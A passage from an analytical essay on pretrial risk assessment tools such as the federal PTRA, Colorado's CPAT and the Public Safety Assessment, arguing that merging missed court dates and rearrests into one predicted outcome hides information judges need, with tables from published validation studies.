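The original version had a ninth factor, outstanding warrants. Stanford Law School (2019) describes a 2007 study that removed it because it did not significantly predict "pretrial outcome". That may have been the right decision, but a test against a merged outcome would not reveal whether an open warrant predicted missed dates but not arrests, or predicted more of one and less of the other. The R Street Institute (2023) records an update in 2009 and a revision in 2016, and lists the same three outcomes for the revised tool. When Florida State University (2021) tested the revised version in Palm Beach County, it defined pretrial failure in the same way.

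RDA Consulting's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Study* (2024) evaluates the use of Ohio's tool in Yolo County, California, and reports that more than 50 jurisdictions have adopted it. An officer scores seven items: age at first arrest, recent warrants for missing court, past jail stays, employment, housing stability, recent illegal drug use and the severity of any drug problem. A total of 0 to 2 is low risk, 3 to 5 is moderate and 6 to 9 is high.

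University of Cincinnati's *Ohio Risk Assessment System Pre-Trial Tool (PAT)* (2014) assigns 1 point for a first arrest before the age of 32 and up to 2 for failure-to-appear warrants in the past two years. A second fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) says the developers did not base the points on how strongly each factor was related to the outcomes. A defendant with an early first arrest can score 3, which falls in the moderate category, either by having two warrants for missing court or by having three earlier stays in jail and recent drug use, without ever having missed a hearing.

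The Ohio Administrative Code rule *Ohio risk assessment system*, current to September 2024, selects the family of tools that includes this one. The statute behind the rule asks for an instrument that assesses the risk of reoffending and the need for rehabilitation, but it does not mention court attendance. A judge who took that description literally would read a high pretrial score as a forecast of crime, even though two of its points may have come from missed court dates.

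#### The federal tool

The federal courts introduced their tool in fiscal year 2010. Researchers built it from records of about 200,000 defendants released between 2001 and 2007. Its scores run from 0 to 15 and are grouped into five categories. In 2018, Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks tested it on 85,369 later defendants in *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)*. Their paper reports each outcome separately, which makes it the best published evidence on how a combined score relates to its parts.

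| Category | Missed court | Any new arrest | Violent arrest | Revocation | Any arrest, missed date or revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.7% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 8.5% | 1.3% | 12.6% | 19.9% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 13.0% | 2.1% | 18.6% | 29.1% |
| 5 (highest) | 4.6% | 16.5% | 2.9% | 22.5% | 36.1% |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

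Every outcome becomes more common from one category to the next, and the score ranks people about equally well for missed dates, arrests and violence. Cohen and colleagues reasonably call this "remarkable", since nobody designed the score to predict violence in particular.

The last column is much less informative than the others. A judge who hears that people in the top category fail 36 percent of the time might picture people who flee or commit new crimes, but fewer than 5 percent of them missed court and fewer than 3 percent had a violent arrest. Across the whole sample, 13.8 percent had some kind of failure, but only 7.8 percent had a new arrest or missed a court date. The other 6 percent, more than two-fifths of all failures, had their release revoked without either event appearing in the data. The researchers could not count arrests by federal officers, so some of these people may have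 committed new crimes, but most had probably broken a condition of release.

Revocation also depends on how closely officers watch people. Judges tend to put more conditions on people who look risky, which gives them more rules to break and officers more chances to notice violations. This may partly explain why the score's AUC is highest for revocation. Only 1.7 percent of the sample missed a court date, and missed dates account for at most one failure in eight. A new tool trained on these data with the same merged target would be close to a revocation and arrest score, with attendance contributing very little.

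The tool gives points for citizenship status, which seems much more likely to affect whether a defendant leaves the country than whether he commits a burglary. In a combined score, those points also make a foreign defendant appear more dangerous. U.S. Courts' *Pretrial Risk Assessment* still describes the tool as covering missed court appearances, new arrests and technical violations together.

#### Colorado's tool and its revision

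Researchers in Colorado built the CPAT in 2012 using data on 2,000 defendants in ten counties. Its twelve items include having a phone, contributing to the rent or mortgage, past alcohol problems, age at first arrest and pending cases, but not past missed court dates. Court officials complained about this omission when Terranova and Ward surveyed them in 2018, and it is strange for a tool partly meant to predict missed court dates.

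In the data used to build it, both outcomes rose across the tool's four categories:

| Category | Missed court | New filing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 5% | 9% |
| 2 | 15% | 20% |
| 3 | 23% | 31% |
| 4 (highest) | 49% | 42% |

A new filing is more likely than a missed court date in the lower three categories, but less likely in the highest. From category 3 to category 4, the risk of missing court more than doubles while the risk of a new filing rises by only about a third, so a judge who took the higher category mainly as a warning about crime would be misreading it.

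The tool did worse on later cases. For defendants from 2015 and 2016, its AUC was 0.58 for predicting either a missed court date or a new arrest, and 0.54 for predicting each one alone. For violent arrests it was also 0.54, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.63, which includes the 0.50 expected from guessing. Terranova and Ward's conclusion that the tool validates for all outcomes is therefore too strong for violent arrests.

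The combined figure is higher than the other two partly because of how the test counts mistakes. Suppose a man with a high score attends every hearing but is arrested for theft. His score is an error if the test counts only missed court dates, but a success if it counts either missed dates or arrests. A tool can therefore look better when tested on the combined outcome than on either of the judge's separate concerns, court appearance and public safety.

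Terranova and Ward then built a revised version, using machine learning to choose among features, and recommended it in 2020. It has nine items, now including past missed court dates, but still gives one score. In a pilot, an earlier draft raised the AUC for either outcome from 0.60 to 0.65. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for missed dates but only from 0.57 to 0.59 for new arrests, and it stayed at 0.57 for violence. Nearly all the improvement was in predicting attendance, which can't be seen from the combined figure alone.

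The final version separates its lowest category from the rest much better than it separates the other categories from each other. From the second category to the fourth, the rate of missed court dates rises only from 29 to 34 percent, and the rate of new arrests from 18 to 26 percent.

All four tools have therefore gone through revision or retesting since their launch, but none of the revisions divided the score by outcome.

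### The Partnership on AI's objection

Among the requirements that the Partnership on AI published in 2019 is a ban on scores of this kind. Partnership on AI's *Requirement 3* applies it to outcomes "for which different interventions are appropriate", and gives missed court and rearrest as its main example. The argument goes like this:

1. People miss court and commit new crimes for different reasons.
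2. Courts can reduce the two risks only by different measures.
3. Nobody can readily interpret a high score that might reflect either risk, or both.
4. So a tool should report a separate score for each outcome.

The Partnership adds that a combined score may violate local law in places that allow detention on only one ground, but it considers merging wrong for statistical reasons regardless of the law.

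Its example for the first premise is childcare. A parent who cannot find a babysitter is more likely to miss a hearing, and probably no more likely to commit a crime. This is plausible, but a risk tool uses features that predict failure, whether or not they explain it, and the same feature can predict two outcomes that have different causes. None of the four tools has an item on childcare. Their items cover drug use, work and past arrests, which might well be related to both risks. For example, an addiction can make someone forget a hearing and also lead him to steal.

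Records from Colorado give the premise mixed support. Missed court dates and new charges do tend to occur in the same people. Among the 851 people in the pilot who missed court, 30 percent also faced a new charge, compared with 17 percent of those who attended. If the outcomes had been independent, about 168 people would have had both, rather than 254. The federal sample shows the same tendency, although it has so few missed dates that the overlap is hard to measure.

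Some of that overlap comes from record-keeping. Colorado officials told Terranova and Ward that courts often record a failure to appear when the defendant is in custody somewhere else. A new arrest can therefore cause the missed date, even if no trait of the defendant makes both more likely. Jail can also reduce the overlap, because if the same court jails a defendant after a new arrest, guards bring him to his next hearing. Without the dates of each event, researchers cannot tell which effect is larger.

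The first premise is true but too weak to support the conclusion. The argument needs a stronger version of it, that the facts a tool records predict the two outcomes differently enough to change how the tool ranks people.

The premise about remedies is the most convincing. A reminder or a lift to court could do a lot for defendant A, whose main risk is missing a hearing, but almost nothing about B's risk of a new offence. Courts don't need a score to assign cheap and harmless measures such as text reminders, which they could send to everyone. But electronic monitoring and jail cost a great deal and burden the defendant, and a court can justify them only by a particular risk.

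The same premise applies beyond the Partnership's main example. It implies that an appearance score should not merge deliberate flight with unintentional absence, because reminders work only for the second. Dividing a combined score into an appearance score and an arrest score is therefore only a start, and even a separate arrest score merges shoplifting with murder. A builder could keep dividing until no category had enough cases to learn from. The wording of the requirement suggests a sensible limit, which is to separate two outcomes only when the court would respond to them differently.

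A judge who sees a combined risk of 33.5 percent can infer only that neither separate risk is above 33.5 percent and that the two add up to at least that much. Any pair of risks within those limits is possible, including A's risks, B's risks, and an 18.5 percent chance of each outcome.

Publishing the separate rates for each category partly solves the problem. Colorado's original table did this, so a judge can see that about half of the people in the top category missed court. But those rates are averages over everyone in the category. If half of them resemble A and half resemble B, the averages describe neither group. Both the table's usefulness to a judge deciding about one person and the best defence of the combined score depend on how similar the people in each category are.

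### The defence of a single score

Supporters of combined scores can fairly say that a builder with few records needs every failure. The University of Cincinnati team tested the Ohio tool on 452 defendants, of whom 16 percent, or about 72, missed court or had a new arrest. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures for each feature in a model. With the tool's seven items, 72 failures are barely enough for one formula, and a builder who split them between two would be fitting mostly noise.

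Pooling the two outcomes helps most when a feature affects both in a similar way, because every failure then helps estimate the same weight. When the effects differ, adding cases makes the estimate more precise, but the weight still suits neither purpose. The argument for pooling is also much weaker for large systems. If 1.7 percent of the federal tool's original 200,000 defendants missed court, as in the later sample, that would be about 3,400 people, which is plenty to fit a separate formula with eleven items.

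Pooling should help most with predicting violence, since violent arrests are rare almost everywhere. Only 51 people in the Colorado data from 2015 and 2016 had one. But the tool built this way did not detectably predict violence there, although the federal score predicts it fairly well.

Cohen and colleagues defend the single score on the grounds that it is simple, it predicts several outcomes with reasonable accuracy, and the available data may not support separate scales. They acknowledge that newer tools such as the PSA have moved towards a scale for each outcome. Simplicity matters if it persuades people to use the tool. In 2014, federal officers completed only half of their assessments before the judge first decided on release, but by 2018 they completed about 75 percent by then. However, an officer would ask the same questions and check the same records for two scores as for one. A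 computer can calculate the second score, so the only extra work for people would be the judge's reading of another number.

The most interesting defence of merging the two outcomes is that a judge may lose nothing by having only one score. If the same people are at high risk of both outcomes, because both reflect some underlying tendency to get into trouble, a combined score would rank defendants in the same order as two separate scores would.

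The exact condition is this. Let x be everything the tool records about a defendant. Merging is harmless if there is a single number s, calculated from x, such that P(F), P(C) and P(F or C) all depend on x only through s, and all three rise as s rises. In that case:

- Anyone with a higher risk of missing court also has a higher risk of a new arrest.
- Two people with the same combined risk have the same risk of missing court and the same risk of a new arrest.
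- A clerk could print a table that converts each combined score into the two separate risks, and it would be correct for every defendant and not only on average.

The condition would also resolve the complaint about how to weigh the two harms. If both risks rise with s, so does the expected harm, whether a crime is ten or a hundred times as harmful as a missed court date. The ranking would be right for any positive weights, but the judge would still need the table to know how high each risk was.

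Defendants A and B do not meet the condition, because their combined risk is the same but their separate risks are opposite. Carers of small children would not meet it either, because they are more likely than others to miss court and less likely to be arrested. The question is how common such people are among real defendants.

The federal figures are weaker evidence for the defence than they first appear. Missed dates, arrests and violent arrests all rise at every step, and each is at least six times as common in the highest category as in the lowest. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that the different outcomes were correlated in New York City. But the condition is about individuals, and the federal table gives averages, which can rise together even when the condition fails badly.

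Suppose a tool puts 1,000 people in a low category and 1,000 in a high category. Each person in the low category has a 5 percent chance of missing court and a 5 percent chance of a new arrest. In the high category, 500 people have A's risks and 500 have B's.

| | Low category | High category | AUC of combined score | AUC of a separate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 5% | 17.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
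| New arrest | 5% | 17.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Both rates rise from the low category to the high one, and the combined score ranks people for each outcome almost as well as the federal tool does. But the 17.5 percent rate in the high category is an average. Everyone there has a 30 percent risk of one outcome and a 5 percent risk of the other, and the judge cannot tell which risk is which. The separate scores in the last column do better because each picks out only the 500 people at high risk of that outcome.

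The federal results are therefore consistent with either a harmless merger or one that hides half of what a judge needs to know. A direct test would compare people who have the same combined score. If the condition holds, those with past missed dates should be no more likely than the others to miss court again, and those with pending charges should be no more likely to have a new arrest. If either group has a higher rate, the combined score has lost information that was in the file. Cohen and colleagues could have run this test on their 85,369 cases, but they tested only total scores and categories, not the individual items.

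## Training on appearance data or on crime data

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) used New York City data to run a test much like the one Cohen and colleagues could have run on the federal tool. They trained the same kind of model on the same defendants five times, changing only the outcome it had to predict. The five versions put different people at the top of the list. If one underlying tendency drove both missed court dates and new arrests, the top of each list should have been roughly the same. Choosing which outcome in the city's records to predict was therefore, in effect, choosing which goal the model would serve.

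### The New York City study

The researchers started with all 1,460,462 cases from arrests in the city between November 2008 and November 2013. They dropped cases in which the police had given the person a ticket with a court date and cases that ended at the first hearing. That left 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. They set aside about 203,000 of these for a final check and worked with the other 554,689.

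Judges released 73.6 percent of these defendants. Of the people they released, 15.2 percent missed court and 25.8 percent were rearrested, including 1.9 percent for murder, rape or robbery.

The main model predicts only missed court dates, because that is the only risk judges are supposed to consider under New York law. It uses the current charge, the criminal record, past missed dates and age, but not race. It consists of many small decision trees, each of which sorts people with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have missed court before. Training adds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model's AUC is 0.707, no better than that of some simple point scales.

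To compare the model with the judges, the researchers simulated a court that follows the model:

1. They ranked the defendants in a test set by predicted risk and released the safest 73.6 percent, the same share as the judges.
2. If the judge had also released a defendant, they used what that defendant really did.
3. If the judge had jailed him, they assumed he would have missed court as often as released people with the same recorded characteristics.

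Of every 1,000 defendants who came before the judges, about 113 were released and missed court. Under the model, that number falls to 85, a drop of 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the court could keep the number at 113 and jail 15.4 percent of defendants instead of 26.4 percent, about 42 percent fewer people.

The third step is the doubtful one because a judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that the records omit. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation under the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient fifth of judges would have missed court. The calculation still showed a 14.4 percent drop in missed court dates.

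They also made a comparison that didn't require guessing whether jailed people would have missed court. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and had 9.9 percent fewer missed court dates. If the court had jailed the same number of extra people by choosing those the model ranked as riskiest among the defendants released by the most lenient judges, missed dates would have fallen by 20.1 percent. Because all of these defendants had been released, the researchers knew who had missed court.

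This is strong evidence that the judges did a poor job of ranking defendants by their risk of missing court. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a city adopted the model, because the simulation assumes that judges would always follow it, and Utah's judges often departed from the PSA.

### When "crime" means a missed court date

The paper's abstract describes the main result as a reduction in crime, but a footnote explains that "crime" in the New York analysis is shorthand for failure to appear. The main figure therefore does not include burglaries, though someone who read only the abstract could easily conclude that the model would prevent a quarter of those committed by released defendants in the city.

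The model's predictions also show which goal it serves. The researchers summarized them with a linear formula, in which each court date a defendant has missed adds about 2.3 percentage points to the predicted risk. With the other recorded facts held constant, a violent felony charge lowers the prediction by about 2.5 points and a gun charge by about 1.8.

Lowering the risk score slightly for a gun charge may be sensible for predicting attendance. But a judge who took the score for a crime forecast would be treating the charge as a sign of slightly lower danger. Some of the pattern may also come from selective labels, since judges jail many people charged with violence and the data can't show whether they would have returned to court.

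### Omitted-payoff bias

Suppose a judge and a model each release 80 of the same 100 defendants. Of those the judge releases, 14 miss court and 2 commit an assault. Of those the model releases, 10 miss court and 8 commit an assault. A researcher who counts only missed court dates will conclude that the model makes better decisions, although most people would prefer the judge's.

Kleinberg and colleagues call this error omitted-payoff bias. It arises when a researcher evaluates decisions by one outcome while the decision-maker also cares about others. It could affect even a study of New York, since a judge there may worry about danger whatever the statute says. Some of her apparent mistakes about attendance would then be deliberate choices to protect public safety.

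To test for this, the researchers checked how the model trained on missed court dates would affect other outcomes, then trained new versions on those outcomes. The table shows the change in each outcome compared with the judges' decisions, with the same share of defendants released throughout.

| Model trained on | Missed court | Any new arrest | Violent arrest | Murder, rape or robbery | Missed court or any arrest |
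|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | −24.7% | −11.1% | −15.0% | −13.3% | −12.1% |
| Any new arrest | −15.0% | −17.7% | −30.9% | −40.9% | −14.2% |
| Violent arrest | −2.5% | −9.1% | −43.2% | −57.2% | −6.8% |
| Murder, rape or robbery | −3.4% | −8.4% | −42.8% | −57.3% | −6.4% |
| Missed court or any arrest | −19.5% | −17.0% | −27.5% | −35.1% | −14.8% |

Every figure is negative, which means the model's decisions beat the judges' on all five outcomes, whichever outcome the researchers trained it on. If the judges had been accepting more missed court dates to prevent violence, they should have done better than the attendance model on violence, but they did worse. The test therefore addresses the concern about omitted payoffs fairly well, at least for the outcomes in the table.

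The choice of target still matters. Each model does best on the outcome it was trained to predict, and some of the differences are very large. The attendance model reduces arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 percent, less than a quarter of the 57.3 percent that a model trained on those crimes achieves without jailing more people. The violence model achieves only about a seventh of the possible reduction in missed court dates.

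For every 10,000 defendants, replacing the attendance model with the one trained on murder, rape and robbery would mean about 62 fewer arrests for those crimes and 242 more missed court dates, or roughly four missed dates for each arrest avoided. At Dane County's figure of $1,400 each, the missed dates would cost about $339,000. If each avoided arrest represented one prevented crime, those crimes would have cost about $7.4 million at Mayson's figure for aggravated assault.

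On those figures the trade looks excellent. New York law does not let a judge make it.

The violence figures are probably less reliable than those for missed dates. Judges had jailed a large share of the people charged with murder, rape or robbery, so the simulation relies more on guesses about what those people would have done if released. The figures also measure violence by arrests, which are an imperfect record of it.

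The choice of safety target also affects the results in the table. A developer who wants to prevent serious violence but trains on all arrests, because there are more of them, gets a reduction of 40.9 percent instead of 57.3 percent. The combined target achieves only 35.1 percent and ranks fourth out of five on both measures of violence, as one would expect if common outcomes dominate a combined label.

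Judges might also care about goals that the outcome data don't record, such as racial equality. When the researchers changed the release rule directly so that it jailed no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, the reduction in missed court dates barely changed, at 24.6 percent.

Judges may also have sympathized with defendants because of their jobs or families, which the New York data did not cover. To address this, Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which researchers gave guidelines based on predicted risk to eight of 16 judges, chosen at random. Those judges moved their decisions towards the guidelines. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already balancing everything they cared about would have ignored the advice. That conclusion seems hasty, because a judge might also follow official guidelines to avoid blame if a released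 defendant commits a crime.

### Why a correlated target is still the wrong one

In New York, released defendants who miss court dates are also more likely to be arrested again. In the test data, about 8 percent both missed a date and had a new arrest, twice the share expected if the two were independent.

| Group | Missed court | Any new arrest | Arrested for murder, rape or robbery |
|---|---|---|---|
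| All released defendants | 15.4% | 25.9% | 1.9% |
| Riskiest 1%, model trained on missed court | 56.4% | 62.7% | 4.8% |
| Riskiest 1%, model trained on any arrest | 44.3% | 71.8% | 6.7% |
| Riskiest 1%, model trained on murder, rape or robbery | 26.3% | 62.2% | 13.6% |

The people each model ranks as riskiest are at high risk of both missing court and being rearrested, but the two lists contain different people. The attendance model's list includes more people who miss court, and the arrest model's list includes more who are rearrested. Random error is an unlikely explanation, because if both models were imperfect measures of the same tendency, the better one should predict both outcomes better. So the condition for harmlessly merging the two risks does not hold in New York, at least for a model this flexible.

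If a New York judge used the arrest model, the simulated results in the table suggest that her defendants would miss fewer court dates on average than they do now, because the risk of arrest is correlated with the risk of missing court. But the model would not give her a lawful reason to jail a particular defendant. It ranks people by how likely police are to arrest them again, and more than half of the released people it ranked highest came to court every time.

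The simulation also understates the harm of choosing the wrong target, because the court in it can only release or jail people. Jail prevents both missed hearings and new crimes, so jailing someone because he might miss a hearing also prevents any robbery he would have committed in the meantime.

Measures that address only court attendance don't also reduce crime. For example, if a court sent text reminders to the defendants ranked most likely to miss a hearing, it would have no reason to expect fewer robberies.

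### The national data

Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties between 1990 and 2009 to see whether the results held elsewhere. Judges in most of those counties were supposed to consider public safety as well as appearance, so they trained this model on a combined label that counted either a missed court date or a new arrest. About 31 percent of released defendants had at least one of the two.

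If judges had followed the model's predictions while releasing the same share of defendants, missed court dates and new arrests would have fallen by 18.8 percent. Alternatively, they could have jailed 24.5 percent fewer people without increasing the rate of these failures. The judges released more than half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 77 percent of those released then missed court or had a new arrest.

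The paper compares the national gain of 18.8 percent with New York's 24.7 percent and finds the gains at least as large in New York. But the two figures define "crime" differently. The national figure uses the combined outcome, and the New York model trained and tested on that outcome gains only 14.8 percent. With the same definition in both places, the national gain is larger. The comparison is still rough because the national data cover only felonies, but it shows that a change in the outcome being predicted can easily be mistaken for a difference between cities.

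The combined label fits the law in most of these counties better than a label based only on missed court dates would, but it doesn't show how much of the 18.8 percent came from missed dates.

### Which mistakes do judges make?

Economists later searched New York's records for judges' errors, and they also had to define an error. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2021) used failure to appear, the outcome New York law names. Rambachan criticizes the earlier study for comparing a model with all the judges pooled together, which assumes that the judges share the same preferences and private information about defendants.

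Rambachan instead tested the 25 busiest judges one at a time. Suppose a judge releases a group of older white defendants who then miss court 40 percent of the time, and jails another group of older white defendants with better records. More lenient judges have released many people like those she jailed, and their results show that the jailed group would have missed court at most 25 percent of the time. She could have prevented missed dates by swapping the two groups. If her goal in release decisions is to avoid missed dates, neither leniency nor something she noticed in the courtroom can explain her choice.

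At least five of the 25 judges (20 percent) made errors of this kind, even when the test allowed them to treat defendants differently by race and age. The errors were concentrated among defendants with very high or very low predicted risk.

That condition matters because a judge who jails a man for his violent record, although he always comes to court, would look mistaken in this test even if she predicted his attendance perfectly and was worried about something else. Rambachan partly allows for this with a version in which judges can treat felony and misdemeanor charges differently, and the share of judges with errors then rises to 32 percent. The results were similar when the outcome was a missed court date or a new arrest. Concern about serious violence could still explain some of the apparent errors.

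The paper's policy simulations have the same limit because they judge results only by missed court dates and the number of people in jail. Replacing the error-prone judges with an algorithm only for defendants at the extremes never made results worse by these measures, while replacing them for all defendants sometimes did. A policy that jailed fewer violent defendants who reliably come to court would count as an improvement.

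Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, made the opposite choice with the same city's records. They merged missed court dates and rearrests into one outcome, although they note that state law allows judges to consider only the risk of missed dates. They asked whether judges release white and Black defendants at different rates when the two have the same potential for misconduct. Nobody can observe that potential in jailed people, so they looked at how misconduct rates change from stricter to more lenient judges and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone.

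The gap in release rates was 6.8 percentage points, and by the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points remained after accounting for differences in risk. Because the choice of outcome might produce omitted-payoff bias, the researchers tried others. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. When they counted only violent arrests, the unexplained part rose to 6.8 points, as large as the entire gap.

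A rare outcome could have this effect because the method subtracts an amount that depends on the difference in average risk between the two groups, and that difference must be small when few people in either group have the outcome. So the finding that judges treat the groups unequally holds for every choice of target, but the estimated size of the inequality changes. Arnold and colleagues add that if police are quicker to rearrest Black defendants, using arrest as the target exaggerates those defendants' risk and hides some of the discrimination. That is a good reason to take the result for missed court dates seriously, whatever one thinks of the legal question.

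Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who already had a risk tool in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The tool scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest separately, each from 1 to 6. Only the arrest score can trigger a recommendation to detain, but the researchers judged each decision by whether the defendant either missed court or was arrested again.

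The study compared 62 judges with the tool at each judge's own release rate, so that more lenient judges would not look less skilled. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. Overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, and nearly 70 percent of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

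Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges performed poorly because the study counted missed court dates while the judges were trying to prevent assaults. They measured missed dates, new arrests and violent arrests separately, then combined them in a measure that weighted each by its social cost. The results were similar every time, so it is hard to attribute the judges' poor record to a different goal.

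These studies all find that many judges rank defendants poorly, and none of them relies entirely on one target. Even if judges predict both risks poorly, a court may still need a different tool for each.

### Recidivism tools at bail hearings

Courts sometimes use a tool that its developers built for a different decision. The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial product that mainly served agencies that supervise people in the corrections system. Broward County, Florida, also used its scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and a 2016 ProPublica investigation made those scores widely known.

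The general recidivism scale in COMPAS predicts a new arrest within two years. That is a reasonable outcome to predict for someone starting probation, but it is poorly suited to a bail hearing.

Most people on probation have been convicted, while a bail court sees everyone the police have recently arrested, including people whose charges prosecutors will soon drop. The same questionnaire answers may indicate different levels of risk in the two groups, so the court would have to test the scale on its own defendants before relying on its probabilities.

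The two-year period causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a case will last four months. One defendant has a steady 1.5 percent chance of arrest each month. Another is feuding with his neighbour and has a 10 percent chance of arrest over those four months, then 0.5 percent a month afterward.

| Defendant | Arrest within four months | Arrest within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady risk | 6% | 30% |
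| Feuding neighbour | 10% | 19% |

A tool that perfectly predicts risk over two years ranks the first man as riskier, but the second is riskier during the period the judge is responsible for. Dividing every score by a constant would not fix this, because the men would stay in the same wrong order.

The recidivism scale's target also excludes court attendance. Its designers had little reason to include it, because after sentencing there is usually no trial left to miss. Defendants in Broward County received a separate COMPAS score for failure to appear, and a judge there could look at both. A court that adopted only the recidivism score would have no forecast of attendance.

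A score trained on crime data might happen to improve attendance somewhat. In New York, the model trained on new arrests reduced missed court dates by 15 percent. But that model was trained on the city's own defendants while their cases were pending, and a score borrowed from elsewhere that covers a two-year period would probably do worse.

The mismatch can also run the other way, when a judge must weigh more than the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that an algorithm could improve sentencing. A sentencing judge considers deterrence, retribution and remorse as well as the risk of a new offence, so predicting that risk does little to show whether a sentence was right. The researchers chose to study bail because the law gives judges a much narrower job there.

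### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, describes a broader version of the problem, in which algorithms often "predict one thing, while hoping for another". Its main example is an imaginary smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. He cannot resist Doritos, so he used to buy only small bags. Because he always finishes them, the pantry starts ordering large ones, which leaves him worse off even though its predictions of what he will eat are excellent.

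The pantry's makers wanted to know what he prefers, which is a mental state, but they had data only on his behavior. This has been called an inversion problem because someone has to work backwards from the behavior to the state of mind. Sonar poses a similar problem. A submarine commander cannot see the ocean floor, and she can work out where it is from the time an echo takes to return only if she knows how sound travels through water.

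The paper's description fits flight closely, though the paper is not about bail, because flight depends on an intent that court records do not show. It fits arrest data less well, because the information missing from those data is mostly about what people did, not their state of mind.

The authors warn that a model trained to copy experts, such as judges, will learn their bad habits along with their expertise. The New York researchers had trained a similar model to predict whom judges would jail, without data on who later missed court. When the share of defendants jailed rose by 6.6 percentage points, this model reduced missed court dates by 13.4 percent, compared with 9.9 percent for real judges and 20.1 percent for the model trained on missed dates.

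The likely reason is that the imitation averages out whatever distracted a judge on a particular day. But it would keep any habit that judges share, including jailing people because they seem dangerous in a state that forbids it. A model trained on past decisions reproduces the judges' goals even if no one has stated them.

More court records could help a developer predict missed dates more precisely, but they would not show which absent defendants were fleeing. To predict flight, the developer would first have to sort the absences, perhaps by the contact test that Kennedy and colleagues suggest, and then train the tool on those that look like flight.

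## Separate scores and how the decision recombines them

A judge who has two accurate scores for a defendant, one for missed court dates and one for new arrests, still has to make a single decision. If a man always comes to court but keeps stealing, she can't both release him and jail him. Someone has to combine the two risks at some point, so a supporter of combined scores can reasonably ask what the court gains by keeping them separate until then.

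Release or jail is a single choice, but a judge can impose several conditions of release at once. She can require text reminders to reduce the risk of a missed court date and a no-contact order to reduce the risk to public safety, without deciding which risk matters more. She has to compare the two risks only when a measure is harsh enough to need a strong justification, or when the court has too few officers to supervise everyone.

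In a combined tool, the weights given to the two goals follow from how often each kind of failure occurs in the training data, and nobody chooses them. When the goals have to be compared, separate scores let a local committee choose and publish the weights, or let each judge apply her own.

### The Public Safety Assessment, step by step

The PSA is the main example of a tool with separate scores. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (2021), the project that supports courts using the PSA, the tool's developers built it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions and tested it on another 500,000. *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2022) requires courts to report the PSA's three scores separately and forbids combining them. It also forbids calculating the scores by hand, to avoid mistakes, although the arithmetic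 is easy to follow.

A computer looks up nine facts about the defendant and adds points for each outcome. These are the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020):

| Fact about the defendant | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current charge is violent and defendant is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
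| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions (one or two / three or more) | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed court in past two years (once / more) | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
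| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The computer then converts the first two totals to scores from 1 to 6. For missed court, scores 1 through 6 correspond to 0, 1, 2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7 points. For new arrests, they correspond to 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9 or more points. For violence, the judge sees only a flag, which appears at 4 points or more.

Suppose the 24-year-old arrested for stealing a bicycle missed his earlier court date 23 months ago, and that case ended in a misdemeanor conviction without jail. For missed court, he gets 2 points for the absence and 1 for the conviction, and the total of 3 converts to a score of 4. For new arrests, the absence and the conviction add 1 point each, and the total of 2 converts to a score of 2. He has 1 point for violence and no flag.

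The woman with a pending charge is 30 and has no convictions. She gets 1 point for missed court, which converts to a score of 2, and 3 points for new arrests, which convert to a score of 3. She gets no flag. A combined tool gave both people the same score, but the PSA rates him as more likely to miss court and her as more likely to be arrested.

His score also depends on when he missed court. If he had missed court 25 months ago, he would have 2 points for missed court instead of 3, and his score would drop from 4 to 3.

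The separate scores are related because they share several inputs. Anyone who scores 6 for missed court must have a pending charge, a conviction and at least two recent missed dates. Those facts alone add at least 6 points to the total for new arrests, which gives a new-arrest score of at least 4.

Even so, the two scores often differ. In Pierce County, Washington, about 23 percent of people score 5 or 6 for missed court and 16 percent for new arrests, according to research summaries from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research. So at least 7 percent of people there score 5 or 6 for missed court but not for new arrests.

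### How accurate each score is

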